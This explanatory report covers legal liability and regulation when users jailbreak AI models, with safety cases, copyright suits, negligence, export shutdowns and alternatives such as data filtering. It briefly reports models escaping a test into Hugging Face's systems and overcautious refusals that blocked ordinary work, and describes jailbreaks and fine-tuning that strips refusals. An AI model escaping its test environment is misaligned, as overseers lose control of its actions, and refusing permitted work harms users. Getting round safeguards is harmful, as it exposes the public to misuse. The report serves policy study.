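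For harms outside the directive, such as a business's lost income, claimants must mostly rely on ordinary national rules. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have made it easier to prove fault, but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament argued in October over whether to revive it. Socialists and Greens want AI companies to answer for harm like other manufacturers, while the leading centre-right negotiator thinks the AI Act is enough. In the UK, the Law Commission is taking responses to its *Product liability* review until 14 January 2027.

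### The safety case

A company that has to justify its safeguards needs to explain why its test results mean that the model is safe enough. Companies in industries such as nuclear power do this with a safety case. The AI Security Institute's *Safety cases at AISI* defines a safety case for AI as a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four parts of a safety case: the objectives, the arguments that the company has met them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold.

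The simplest safety case is that the model isn't capable enough to cause the harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, calls this an "inability" case and contrasts it with a "control" case, which relies on safeguards. A developer whose model has dangerous knowledge of biology needs a control case.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety case for a hypothetical developer. Its main claim is that the model, with its safeguards, doesn't add more than a set amount of expected harm. To support this, the developer argues that only novices would gain dangerous help from the model, that the safeguards slow them down enough, and that the developer will keep those safeguards working. A novice is defined as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

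The evidence comes from a test in which experts write a representative set of harmful requests and paid testers try to get them answered. The developer records how many answers each tester gets over time, so the test measures how long it takes to get answers instead of giving a simple pass or fail. Testers keep their accounts after doing something that would normally get them banned, but the developer adds the time they would have lost to the ban.

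The developer then estimates how much harm the delay prevents. For any version of the model, the expected yearly harm is

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the damage from each success, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success for someone who spends time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how long people are willing to spend. The uplift is *R* with the safeguarded model minus *R* with no model at all. Safeguards reduce *p*(*t*) by using up time. If a project needs 300 answers at ten a day, it takes 30 days with an unguarded model. If getting past the safeguards takes another 20 days, the attacker needs 50, and some will give up first.

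Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 people a year attempt an attack and each success causes €100 million of damage. Their average chance of success is 1% without the model, 5% with an unguarded model and 1.4% with the safeguarded one. The expected annual damage is then €20 million without the model, €100 million with the unguarded model and €28 million with the safeguarded one. The safeguarded model adds €8 million, so it passes if the limit on added damage is €10 million.

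If the true chance were 1.6% instead of 1.4%, the model would add €12 million and fail. No realistic experiment could detect that difference. The trial with 153 novices couldn't even establish whether AI helped or hindered them, so the developer has to rely on experts' estimates and err on the side of caution. Clymer and colleagues admit that some of their assumptions are false and describe the calculation as a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". The calculation is useful mainly because a regulator can see which number the conclusion depends on and challenge it.

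A universal jailbreak would remove most of the delay that the safeguards cause, because an attacker could reuse it for every request. In the researchers' example simulation, the risk took three months to exceed the limit after such a jailbreak appeared. The developer promises to repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month, so its safety case still holds. The case would fail if an attacker could do great harm within days, or if the deployed safeguards were weaker than the tested ones.

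The case also fails if the model helps people who aren't novices. In its August post on Fable 5, Anthropic worries about state weapons programmes, so it couldn't reuse this argument unchanged for its biology safeguards.

Safety cases can also give false comfort. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but a 2009 review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that people involved had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, because Nimrods had flown for decades. An AI developer with a launch date could easily make the same mistake, so someone else should try to refute its safety case.

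### Why the evidence is hard to judge

Even if thousands of tests find no jailbreak, some may still exist. A developer's claim that nobody has found one is more convincing if the developer also reports who looked, for how long and with what access. Clymer and colleagues propose hiring testers with a record of breaking safeguards, paying them well for success and excluding anyone who owns shares in the company.

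The developer also holds most of the evidence, and may not keep it for long. Anthropic keeps customers' Fable data for 30 days, but under the Product Liability Directive an injured person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. The conversation that caused the harm could be deleted before they sue. The court might not presume a defect because the conversation is missing, since a company has to disclose only what it still has. Longer storage would help claimants but put every user's conversations at more risk.

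Publishing a full test report can create a different problem, because the report may contain prompts that get past the safeguards. A developer could publish the methods and failure rates but show the prompts only to a regulator or court. The directive lets judges protect trade secrets in a similar way, with redacted documents and restricted hearings.

The person who reports a flaw may also have something to gain. Amazon, whose researchers found the Fable 5 jailbreak, sells its own AI models but is also a major investor in Anthropic, so it could gain or lose from reporting the flaw. A neutral tester can run the prompt to check what it does, whatever a rival's motive. The motive matters more for what the rival left out, so the tester should also try the same prompt on other models, including the rival's own.

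### Who could check

Companies normally check their own safeguards first. The EU Code requires signatories to decide who owns, monitors and oversees each risk, and who provides assurance that the controls work, according to DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). But employees may find it hard to oppose a launch.

An independent auditor can examine logs, compare the tested version with the deployed one and check whether the company did what it promised. But the company usually chooses and pays the auditor, so a strict auditor may lose business. A regulator could reduce this problem by choosing the auditor and making the company pay.

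Government testers can use classified knowledge of weapons that private auditors lack. Their independence is less certain when they work for the department that makes the decision, as CAISI does. They also depend on the company for access. The UK institute, for example, couldn't check OpenAI's repairs to GPT-5.5. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues argue that California needs to strengthen its own capacity for evaluation.

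Under protected research access, a company promises not to ban or sue outsiders who test its model in good faith and report what they find. These researchers can study questions the company would prefer to avoid. Criminals might pose as researchers, so the company would have to vet anyone who gets a less restricted model, and it could use the vetting to exclude its critics.

Bounties reach the most people, but an unclaimed bounty is weak evidence that the safeguards work, because someone who found a jailbreak may have sold it elsewhere. Clymer and colleagues suggest that the developer should also buy jailbreaks on black markets once a novice could afford them. The price would also be evidence, since the novice in their safety case could afford a universal jailbreak sold for $20,000, even if an expert had taken months to find it.

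## Who is liable when a user breaks through, and what happens next?

A developer isn't automatically liable when a user gets past its refusal safeguards, but blaming the user isn't a complete defence. Since March 2026, US copyright law has made it hard to hold the maker of a general-purpose model liable for its users' infringements, though the maker can still be liable for copies it makes itself. In negligence law, liability depends largely on whether the developer should have expected the workaround and what it did to prevent it. The consequences range from a quiet fix to losing, within 90 minutes, the right to offer the model.

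### Whose fault is a jailbreak?

Developers argue that the person who jailbreaks a model is the wrongdoer, because that person has used deceptive prompts, broken the terms of service and often worked hard to get an answer the company tried to withhold. On this view, the developer shouldn't have to pay for the harm, just as a lock maker doesn't pay for a burglary when the burglar picks the lock.

One argument for holding developers liable is that they know users will break through. They pay people to attack their models, and Anthropic thinks full robustness is probably impossible. How much the user had to do also matters. The Munich court held OpenAI responsible for song lyrics its model produced, partly because users had done little more than name a song.

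The New York Times and OpenAI have argued about this since the newspaper sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. The complaint included 100 examples of GPT-4 producing several paragraphs of Times articles. In its motion to dismiss, OpenAI (2024) alleged that the newspaper had "paid someone to hack" its products. OpenAI said this took tens of thousands of attempts, exploited a bug, broke the terms of use and relied on feeding the model parts of the same articles. The Times replied that the first few words or sentences of an article were enough, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Refutes OpenAI’s Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts* (2024).

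Both sides therefore agree that the prompts contained text from the articles. If OpenAI's figure is right, each example took at least 200 attempts on average, which few readers would make. But many paywalled pages show the opening of an article for free, and a reader who wants the rest could paste that opening into a chatbot.

The "hack" is still an allegation. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 OpenAI was asking the court for the New York Times's prompts and for permission to question the newspaper's consultant.

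### What ordinary users received

Chat logs are better evidence of what the public gets. OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) reports that its expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 that repeated the publishers' text word for word. The longest passages the experts identified were 29 and 43 words. The publishers' own experts then tried to force the models to repeat articles, using more than 250 million prompts and some models the public can't use. By OpenAI's account, they got parts of fewer than 2.6% of the articles, and on average less than 4.4% of each.

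OpenAI says more than a billion people use its models each week. If each had one conversation, even a rate of 24 in 20 million would produce about 1,200 such passages a week.

The publishers want the court to stop OpenAI from relying on the sample. In their motion for sanctions (News Plaintiffs, 2026), they allege that OpenAI deleted or compressed billions of conversations and replaced millions of the logs they had asked for, and that this skewed the result in its favour. A magistrate judge had already ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter against repeating books and news articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). As with Anthropic's stronger lyrics guardrails, any evidence that the filter reduced copying would also show that earlier users got copies.

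As of 2 November, Judge Sidney Stein had not ruled on whether OpenAI's copying was fair use (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

### Does a filter still matter after Cox v. Sony?

In April 2025, Stein let the publishers pursue a claim against OpenAI for contributory infringement, which makes one party liable for helping another to infringe. Loeb & Loeb's *New York Times v. Microsoft Corp* (2025) explains that he found it plausible that the companies knew, or should have known, about users' infringements. He also noted their ongoing relationship with users. He did not decide in that ruling whether anyone had infringed.

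The Supreme Court then removed the legal basis for the claim. In *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, music companies had won a $1 billion verdict against Cox, an internet provider that kept serving customers after repeated reports that they were downloading music illegally. On 25 March 2026, all nine justices agreed that Cox wasn't liable. Under the new test, as Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains, a provider is liable only if it intended the infringement, as shown by encouraging it or offering a service tailored to it, meaning one with no substantial lawful use. Knowing about infringement and doing too little to stop it isn't enough. Twelve days later, the court vacated a $46.7 million verdict against another provider, as Jones Day's *ISPs Off the Hook* (2026) notes.

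A general-purpose chatbot has lawful uses. In *The Times's Response to OpenAI's Motion for Judgment on the Pleadings* (2026), The New York Times dropped its claim over users' infringements and tried instead to allege that Microsoft had induced OpenAI's own copying. Judge Stein dismissed the claim about users for good in August and refused to allow the new one, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026).

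After *Cox*, the lack of a filter won't usually make a developer liable for what users do. Sterne Kessler's *Supreme Court Reshapes Contributory Copyright Liability in Cox v. Sony Music* reads the decision as limiting "should-have-done-more" theories, and a claim based on a missing filter is a typical example. A missing filter can still add to other evidence of intent, as in *Grokster* (2005), where the Supreme Court counted a file-sharing company's failure to develop filters against it but said that failure alone wouldn't have been enough. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026) expects product design, marketing and internal messages to remain important. A company that switched off a working lyrics filter and advertised its chatbot as a source of free lyrics could still lose.

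A working filter can even help a copyright owner's case, because it is good evidence that the developer can control its model's outputs. A company is vicariously liable if it profits directly from an infringement that it has the right and ability to stop, even if it didn't know about the infringement. The Supreme Court didn't review that rule, but an appeals court had cleared Cox under it because customers paid the same monthly fee whatever they downloaded. Many chatbot users also pay a flat fee.

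*Cox* also does not protect a company that makes the copy itself. If a court decides that OpenAI, not the user, makes the copy when ChatGPT writes out an article, OpenAI needs another defence. Developers therefore have a strong reason to argue that whoever writes the prompt makes the copy.

The damages for outputs may be modest, however. US courts can award between $750 and $30,000 per infringed work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. If each of the 24 passages infringed a different article, the maximum would be $3.6 million. The Times says that OpenAI and Microsoft infringed 6,030,928 of its articles, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. Even the minimum award would then be about $4.5 billion, if the court counted each article separately. A better filter would reduce the damages for outputs, but it would affect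 the larger sum only by strengthening OpenAI's fair use defence.

### Negligence and misuse that a developer should expect

The *Cox* test applies to copyright, not to injury claims. In a US negligence case, the injured person must show that the developer owed them a duty of care and that its carelessness caused the harm. Another person's crime can break that causal link, but usually not if the risk of that crime was the reason to take care. For example, a landlord who ignores a broken front-door lock can be liable when an intruder attacks a tenant.

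A developer that runs its own chatbot is more like the landlord than the lock maker, because it still controls the system and can repair it. If it ignores a publicly shared jailbreak, it will struggle to blame the user. If it tested carefully and somebody found a new technique the next day, it probably wasn't negligent, even though it could foresee that somebody would eventually succeed.

Victims may still lose if a court finds that the developer owed them no duty. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that gun makers owed no duty to people shot with illegally obtained handguns, partly because the makers were too remote from the shooters. A hospital patient harmed by a cyberattack carried out with help from a jailbroken model would face a similar objection. The patient could answer that the attacker dealt directly with the developer's system and that the developer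 could have closed the attacker's account.

OpenAI has used the misuse argument in a case about a user's own death. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their 16-year-old son's suicide. OpenAI replied that he had broken its terms by getting around its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. His parents allege that ChatGPT itself suggested how to get around the safeguards, by telling him that it could discuss suicide for a story. The court has not made findings on these claims, but if the parents are right, OpenAI could easily have foreseen the evasion.

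Since January 2026, California has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault, so the law largely preserves the defence that a user jailbroke the model.

### When the company overstated its safeguards

A company can also face legal action over what it said about a safeguard. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against claims that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important to them. It doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive, and the company must already have evidence for a factual claim when making it. For example, Anthropic stated that a classifier blocks one reported technique in over 99% of cases. An advertisement that turned this into "blocks 99% of jailbreaks" would be misleading.

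The closest precedent is the FTC's case against Evolv Technologies. In November 2024, the FTC alleged that the company had exaggerated how well its AI-based scanners detected weapons in places such as schools. Evolv settled, agreeing not to make unsupported claims and to let some schools cancel their contracts, but it paid no fine. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. If the company then breaks the resulting order, each violation can cost it up to $53,088.

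The FTC opened a consumer protection investigation of OpenAI in July 2023 and another, covering both OpenAI and Anthropic, in the summer of 2026. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the agency had demanded information from both companies over possible consumer protection violations, reportedly including documents about safety incidents and safeguards. Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026) that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The FTC hasn't announced a finding against either company.

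These investigations could make companies more careful, or could just make them describe their safeguards more vaguely. An official can check a published failure rate much more easily than disprove a claim that safeguards are "industry-leading".

### From a patch to a withdrawal

The table lists the main consequences of a failed safeguard, roughly from mild to severe.

| Consequence | Who can require it | How fast | Does the developer get time to repair? |
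|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Usually the developer itself, sometimes a court or regulator | Hours to weeks | Yes, the repair is the remedy |
| Incident report | EU and California law, and New York law from 2027 | From 24 hours to 15 days, depending on the law and the harm | A repair doesn't stop the clock |
| Narrower access | The developer, the US Commerce Department or the European Commission | At once in the US, probably slower in the EU | Not guaranteed in the US, but the Commission can hold talks first |
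| Damages | A court | Usually years | A repair doesn't cancel past harm |
| Fine | Online safety, privacy, export and AI regulators | Usually months or years | A prompt repair may reduce the fine |
| Suspension | The US Commerce Department and some foreign regulators | Within hours or days | Often only while the service is off |
| Permanent withdrawal | The European Commission, or a privacy regulator that orders deletion | No known case over failed refusals | Probably, because the company can respond first |

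This ranking by severity is only approximate, since $4.5 billion in damages would hurt more than a short suspension. The most severe consequences also don't always come with the most legal protection. A company gets a hearing before it pays damages, but Spencer Fane notes that the Commerce Department gave Anthropic about 90 minutes to comply with the June letter. That is too little time to train and test a new classifier.

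Acting quickly would be easy to justify if a universal jailbreak for biological weapons appeared on a public forum, because months of hearings would be far too slow. The public evidence about the Amazon technique doesn't show anything close to that.

Companies also have a reason not to fight a suspension in court. HSF Kramer observes that Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, and suggests cooperation may get faster results. That is probably right, since a court case could have lasted longer than the 18 days Fable 5 was unavailable. But if every developer settles, courts never decide how much notice a company deserves.

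### Customers who did nothing wrong

Businesses that had built products on Fable 5 lost access when everyone else did. Spencer Fane points out that the 18-day shutdown fell into a gap in typical contracts, which usually offer service credits for short outages and termination rights for long ones. If a customer paid $10,000 a month, a refund for 18 days out of 30 would be $6,000, even if the shutdown had cost it $200,000 in sales. A force majeure clause, which excuses a party from performing because of events outside its control, might cancel even that refund.

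Customers outside the United States have the most to worry about, because a future order might cut off only foreigners. American users may lose some privacy instead. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say it may collect data on users' citizenship and nationality, presumably so it could comply with the order.

Spencer Fane recommends that customers ask for:

- a clause on government-ordered shutdowns, including how quickly the supplier must move them to another model
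- remedies that increase with the length of the shutdown, from notice and lower fees to help with moving and a right to leave
- proof that the supplier can substitute another model
- an agreed division of the cost of new safeguards, and compensation if the supplier breaks its promises to the government
- a statement that no export restriction is pending or threatened, and prompt notice if that changes.

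Large customers may get these terms, but small ones usually have to accept the supplier's standard contract. Notice would have helped little in June, when Anthropic itself had 90 minutes. A tested substitute is more useful, though another American model could receive a similar letter. A business could keep an open-weight model on its own computers, where the developer can't switch it off, but it would have to maintain the safeguards itself.

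The repair can also make a service worse. After Fable 5 returned, its new classifier flagged more harmless coding requests. Spencer Fane suggests that contracts specify whether such a government-mandated change counts as a material change in the service. A customer could make the clause measurable by running the same 1,000 ordinary requests before and after the repair. If refusals rose from 5 to 50, the customer could pay less or leave. Individual subscribers lack this bargaining power and can usually only cancel.

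### Do harsh consequences discourage reporting?

Amazon's researchers found a narrow jailbreak, and within days of Fable 5's release nobody could use the model. The next researcher who finds a jailbreak may hesitate to report it, especially if their own work depends on the model. Developers have a similar problem. Anthropic, for example, has promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks, and the department it tells can take the company's models off the market.

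Decades of software vulnerability reports provide some evidence that public disclosure makes companies fix flaws faster. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Ashish Arora and colleagues, 2010) found that disclosing a flaw made the company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a repair at any given moment. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives companies 90 days before it publishes the details. The average repair time for the flaws it reported fell from about 80 days in 2018 to 52 in 2021, though other changes in the industry may have contributed.

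Legal threats seem to discourage people from reporting flaws. A US Commerce Department agency surveyed about 400 security researchers in 2016, and 60% said fear of legal action might stop them from working with a company to disclose a flaw. Jailbreaking normally breaks a chatbot's terms of service, so outside testers without permission have reason to worry, and OpenAI's use of the word "hack" probably adds to that worry.

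Companies that fear punishment may also hide a failure. Hackers stole data on about 57 million Uber users and drivers in 2016, while the FTC was investigating an earlier breach. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through its bug bounty programme and had them sign agreements to keep quiet. In 2022, a jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing a crime.

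The comparison with software has limits. A good patch usually removes a software flaw, but rewording a blocked jailbreak may make it work again, and anyone can copy a published prompt without technical skill. So ninety days could be too long to leave a dangerous jailbreak open, and publishing the prompt could be unwise even after the company has blocked it. Software companies also rarely lose the right to sell a product because someone reports a flaw, so the studies don't measure the effect of a penalty as severe as the one Anthropic faced.

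Still, the evidence favours punishing concealment and slow repairs more heavily than honest reports. In ordinary export cases, the Commerce Department's guidelines already reduce penalties for companies that voluntarily disclose violations, and treat a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as an aggravating factor. But the guidelines don't cover "is informed" letters, so a developer that reports a jailbreak of its own model has no assurance of better treatment than one that is found out.

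## What are the limits of this approach, and what are the alternatives?

Refusal conditions suit models that a company runs on its own computers, because the company can repair a safeguard when it fails. They work much less well for open-weight models, since anyone who downloads one can remove its refusals. Even for hosted models, strict conditions may drive users to open-weight rivals, and a US licensing system could conflict with the right to free speech. The main alternatives include controlling who may use a model and what it learns in training.

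### When users hold the model themselves

Fable 5's classifiers, account checks and monitoring run on systems that Anthropic controls. Someone who runs a downloaded model can leave out such safeguards, so the file includes only the refusals trained into the model's parameters.

The user can also train away safeguards that were meant to be permanent. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few hundred steps of extra training, or fewer, consistently undid existing methods of making safeguards permanent. (A step is one small adjustment to the model's parameters.) The paper quotes earlier research that helps explain the speed, which found that extra training usually puts a thin "wrapper" around a model's abilities and leaves the abilities unchanged. Developers normally add refusals through this kind of training, so more training can remove them.

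The publisher can't repair the damage. It can release a safer version, but nobody has to install it, and an attacker has a good reason not to.

So refusals can't be a continuing condition for these models in the usual sense. If a law required the refusals to last, the publisher would be in breach as soon as somebody stripped them from one copy, and could do nothing to fix it. If the law applied only to the file as published, the requirement would become a one-time condition. Regulators would then have to do the hard testing before release, which would have to include trying to retrain the model as well as prompting it. The UK's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists stronger safeguards for "irreversible release" among the gaps Britain needs to fill.

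A continuing condition could still apply to the companies that host open-weight models. Large models need expensive hardware, so many people pay a hosting company to run them. That company can filter requests and close accounts, much as Anthropic does. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require hosts to secure the systems they control. A duty to filter requests would go further, but it wouldn't cover people who run models on their own hardware.

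### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues also tested models that never learned the dangerous material. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch after removing biology documents that could help someone make a weapon. They used a list of suspicious terms to flag about 8% of the documents in the main training set. In one version, a classifier then checked the flagged documents from the final stage of training and kept the harmless ones. Running that classifier took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

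Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of dangerous biology, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of extra training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. O'Brien and colleagues report that this is more than ten times the resistance of safeguards added after training.

Someone who wanted to retrain such a model would have to find a great deal of specialist text, since 300 million tokens is roughly 225 million words. But that is less than 0.06% of the 550 billion tokens the researchers trained each model on. A government weapons programme could retrain a model on far more than 300 million tokens.

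The experiment doesn't show how well filtering would work on a frontier model. Even the unfiltered model answered only about half of the multiple-choice questions on dangerous biology correctly, compared with a quarter for guessing, so there wasn't much knowledge to remove. A stronger model might work out some of the missing facts. The questions also tested harmless stand-ins for real weapons knowledge.

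Filtering didn't stop the models from using dangerous information in the prompt, such as text found by a search tool. Adding a second kind of safeguard helped, but none of the defences tested withstood an attacker who both supplied information and retrained the model.

Removing material before training suits some outputs better than others. For lyrics or personal data, it would deal with the copy stored in the model, which an output filter leaves in place. It would work badly for hacking, because a programmer needs much the same knowledge to repair a flaw as to exploit it. It is also difficult to apply to image generators, because they can combine nudity and faces learned from separate pictures.

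Filtering also applies to every user. A company can exempt a vetted virologist from a classifier but not from filtering, because the model never acquired the knowledge. A developer could publish a filtered model and keep an unfiltered one on its own servers for vetted scientists, though it would have to train twice.

### Would strict rules push users to Chinese models?

Five Democratic senators told the administration in a letter of 3 August (Senator Schiff's office, 2026) that its "ad hoc and unpredictable" restrictions encouraged customers to adopt Chinese open-weight models, which are often cheap and easy to deploy. Customers who can't predict whether an American model will be available next month will plan for the possibility that it won't be. The senators noted that shares in one Chinese AI company, already under US trade restrictions, roughly doubled after the June shutdown.

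That rise reflects what investors expected and doesn't show that customers switched. The letter's other example is better evidence. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the senators, Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to investigate because American models refused too much of the work. By their account, it switched because of the refusals and not because the government was unpredictable.

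The senators want Congress to pass a law with clear standards, but they don't conclude that the government should stop restricting models. Such a law would address the uncertainty but not the refusals that hindered Hugging Face.

The argument is also weaker for the most advanced models than for ordinary ones. *After Mythos*, a report by the think tank IAPS, puts China's AI industry roughly seven to eight months behind the American frontier. If that is right, refusals on a new American model can keep its most dangerous abilities from most attackers for several months while defenders repair their systems. Refusals achieve much less when a downloadable model already has the same abilities. For example, Kimi K2.7 could identify the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report, so blocking Fable 5 from finding them mainly inconvenienced Fable 5's users.

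The effect on competition also depends on the kind of law. US export controls on Fable 5 restricted an American company but not its Chinese competitors. The EU ban on sexual images applies to any company that offers a generator in Europe, wherever it is based, so a Chinese developer gains no legal advantage there from weaker safeguards. Neither approach stops someone from running a model they have already downloaded.

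### The free-speech objection

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech. Courts are especially suspicious of a "prior restraint", which forces people to get official permission before they speak. If a model or its answers count as speech, requiring a licence to release the model could be a prior restraint.

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech. The closest precedents are about encryption. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that requiring an export licence for encryption source code was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court then withdrew that opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before they did. The analogy is also imperfect, because programmers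 read source code and use it to explain ideas to each other, while nobody reads billions of parameters that way.

A chatbot's answers look more like speech, though it's unclear whose speech they are. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage to hold that a chatbot's output was protected speech. Users might have the better claim, because the First Amendment also protects the right to receive information.

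A law that required AI models to refuse certain subjects would restrict speech because of its content. Courts usually strike down such a law unless it is narrowly drawn to serve a compelling government interest. A ban on detailed instructions for making a biological weapon might survive. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving even expert advice to designated terrorist groups. But a law that required Fable 5's original block on almost all biology would probably fail. Anthropic could impose that block itself because the First Amendment restrains the government, not private companies. Officials therefore have a reason to prefer voluntary agreements, which courts have reason to examine for government coercion.

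Vagle argues that any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections, even while it is uncertain whether weights count as speech. The usual template for such protections is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which a cinema owner challenged a state film censor. The Supreme Court held that the censor had to go to court and prove its case, that any restraint before the ruling had to be brief, and that the court had to decide promptly.

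If those rules had applied in June, the Commerce Department would have had to take its evidence about Fable 5 to a judge within days. As it was, Anthropic would have had to sue, with little chance of learning what the evidence was. The five senators asked the administration for some similar protections, including notice, a chance to present technical evidence, deadlines and an appeal. They also asked how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable capability.

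These protections needn't prevent fast action. A law could let an official stop a model immediately but make the order expire after, for example, ten days unless a judge extended it. It would be harder to find a judge who could assess a secret jailbreak that quickly, and the judge would probably need help from an independent expert.

### What else could the law control?

The alternatives act at different points, so they fail in different ways.

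| Alternative | What it controls | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting users | Who can use a powerful model | Someone steals or shares access, and small organisations can't get it |
| Filtering training data | What the model knows | Users supply the missing information, and honest scientists lose it too |
| DNA synthesis screening | Who can buy dangerous genetic material | Some sellers don't screen, and it doesn't affect hacking or images |
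| Liability and insurance | What a harmful release costs the developer | The harm exceeds what the developer and its insurer can pay |
| Hazard levels and examiners | Which safeguards a developer must build | The rules arrive late and don't reach developers abroad |

### Checking who the users are

With tiered access, a company gives ordinary users a heavily guarded model and vetted users a more capable or less restricted one. The trusted-partner releases of Mythos 5 and the earlier Mythos Preview worked this way. Vetting distinguishes an honest tester from a thief who sends the same request, which refusals cannot do.

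Restricting access to a model can fail if one partner is careless. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach in April 2026, when an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic launched the restricted programme.

The risk of leaked access grows with the number of partners. *US to evaluate upcoming models* reports that Anthropic shared Mythos Preview with 50 organisations and wanted to add 70, but the White House objected, partly on national security grounds. If each organisation independently had a 1% chance of leaking access in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 39% with 50 organisations and 70% with 120. But every organisation left out has to defend itself with a weaker model. Leaked access is also easier to contain than leaked weights, because the company can close the account.

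Small organisations are the most likely to miss out. A bank can prove who it is and why it needs a hacking model, but a volunteer who maintains widely used free software may have no employer to vouch for them.

### Screening DNA orders

Someone who wants to build a virus from a published genetic sequence usually has to buy DNA. Many suppliers compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. These checks work whichever model the customer consulted, including an open-weight one with its refusals removed.

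Screening software can also miss dangerous sequences. In a 2025 paper in *Science*, Bruce Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft and elsewhere showed that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that some screening programs no longer recognised them. After their makers updated them, the programs caught about 97% of the redesigned sequences most likely to work. Unlike the publisher of an open-weight model, a DNA supplier can apply such an update to all future orders.

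A buyer can still look for a supplier that doesn't screen, or make DNA on a laboratory machine. Screening also can't stop someone who already has a dangerous sample, and it doesn't address chemical weapons. It therefore complements the existing biosecurity duties on AI developers but can't replace them.

### Making developers pay

Liability lets a developer choose its own safeguards and makes it pay if they prove too weak. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports on a House Democrat's draft to help people harmed by AI sue developers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the draft SAFE AI Act, which has supporters in both parties and would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. That rule fits the Hugging Face break-in better than it fits a jailbreak, because in a jailbreak a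 person intends the harm.

Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can lose. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year, so society should be willing to spend up to that much each year to eliminate the risk. A developer worth $10 billion can lose only a tenth of the $100 billion, so it has a financial reason to spend no more than $10 million a year.

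Compulsory insurance would narrow that gap. An insurer could charge less for a model with well-tested safeguards, which would give the developer a reason to improve them before anyone got hurt. But insurers set prices from past losses, and they have almost no data on AI catastrophes. The United States dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power by making plant operators buy private insurance and share the cost of a major accident. An AI scheme could copy this, although the publisher of a free open-weight model may have no revenue to pay the premiums.

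Compensation also works poorly for some harms. Money can't undo the spread of a fake nude picture, and a court may never learn which model an attacker used.

### Fixed hazard levels and resident examiners

Brundage (2026) warns that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether developers' safety claims are accurate. Several American proposals would send in examiners to address this. One, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, would tie the examiners' work to fixed hazard levels. The document names no author, so readers can't tell whose interests it might serve.

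Under the framework, NIST would work with the Department of Energy's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies to publish hazard levels within six months. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. A team of federal examiners would then work inside each leading developer, with full access to its models and facilities, to check that its safeguards matched the hazard. The idea of placing examiners inside companies comes from the oversight of large banks and nuclear plants.

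Resident examiners could see problems that a launch-day test misses, such as a classifier that engineers loosened after launch. But they might also grow too close to the company. Bank regulators rotate their examiners partly for that reason, but the framework doesn't mention rotation.

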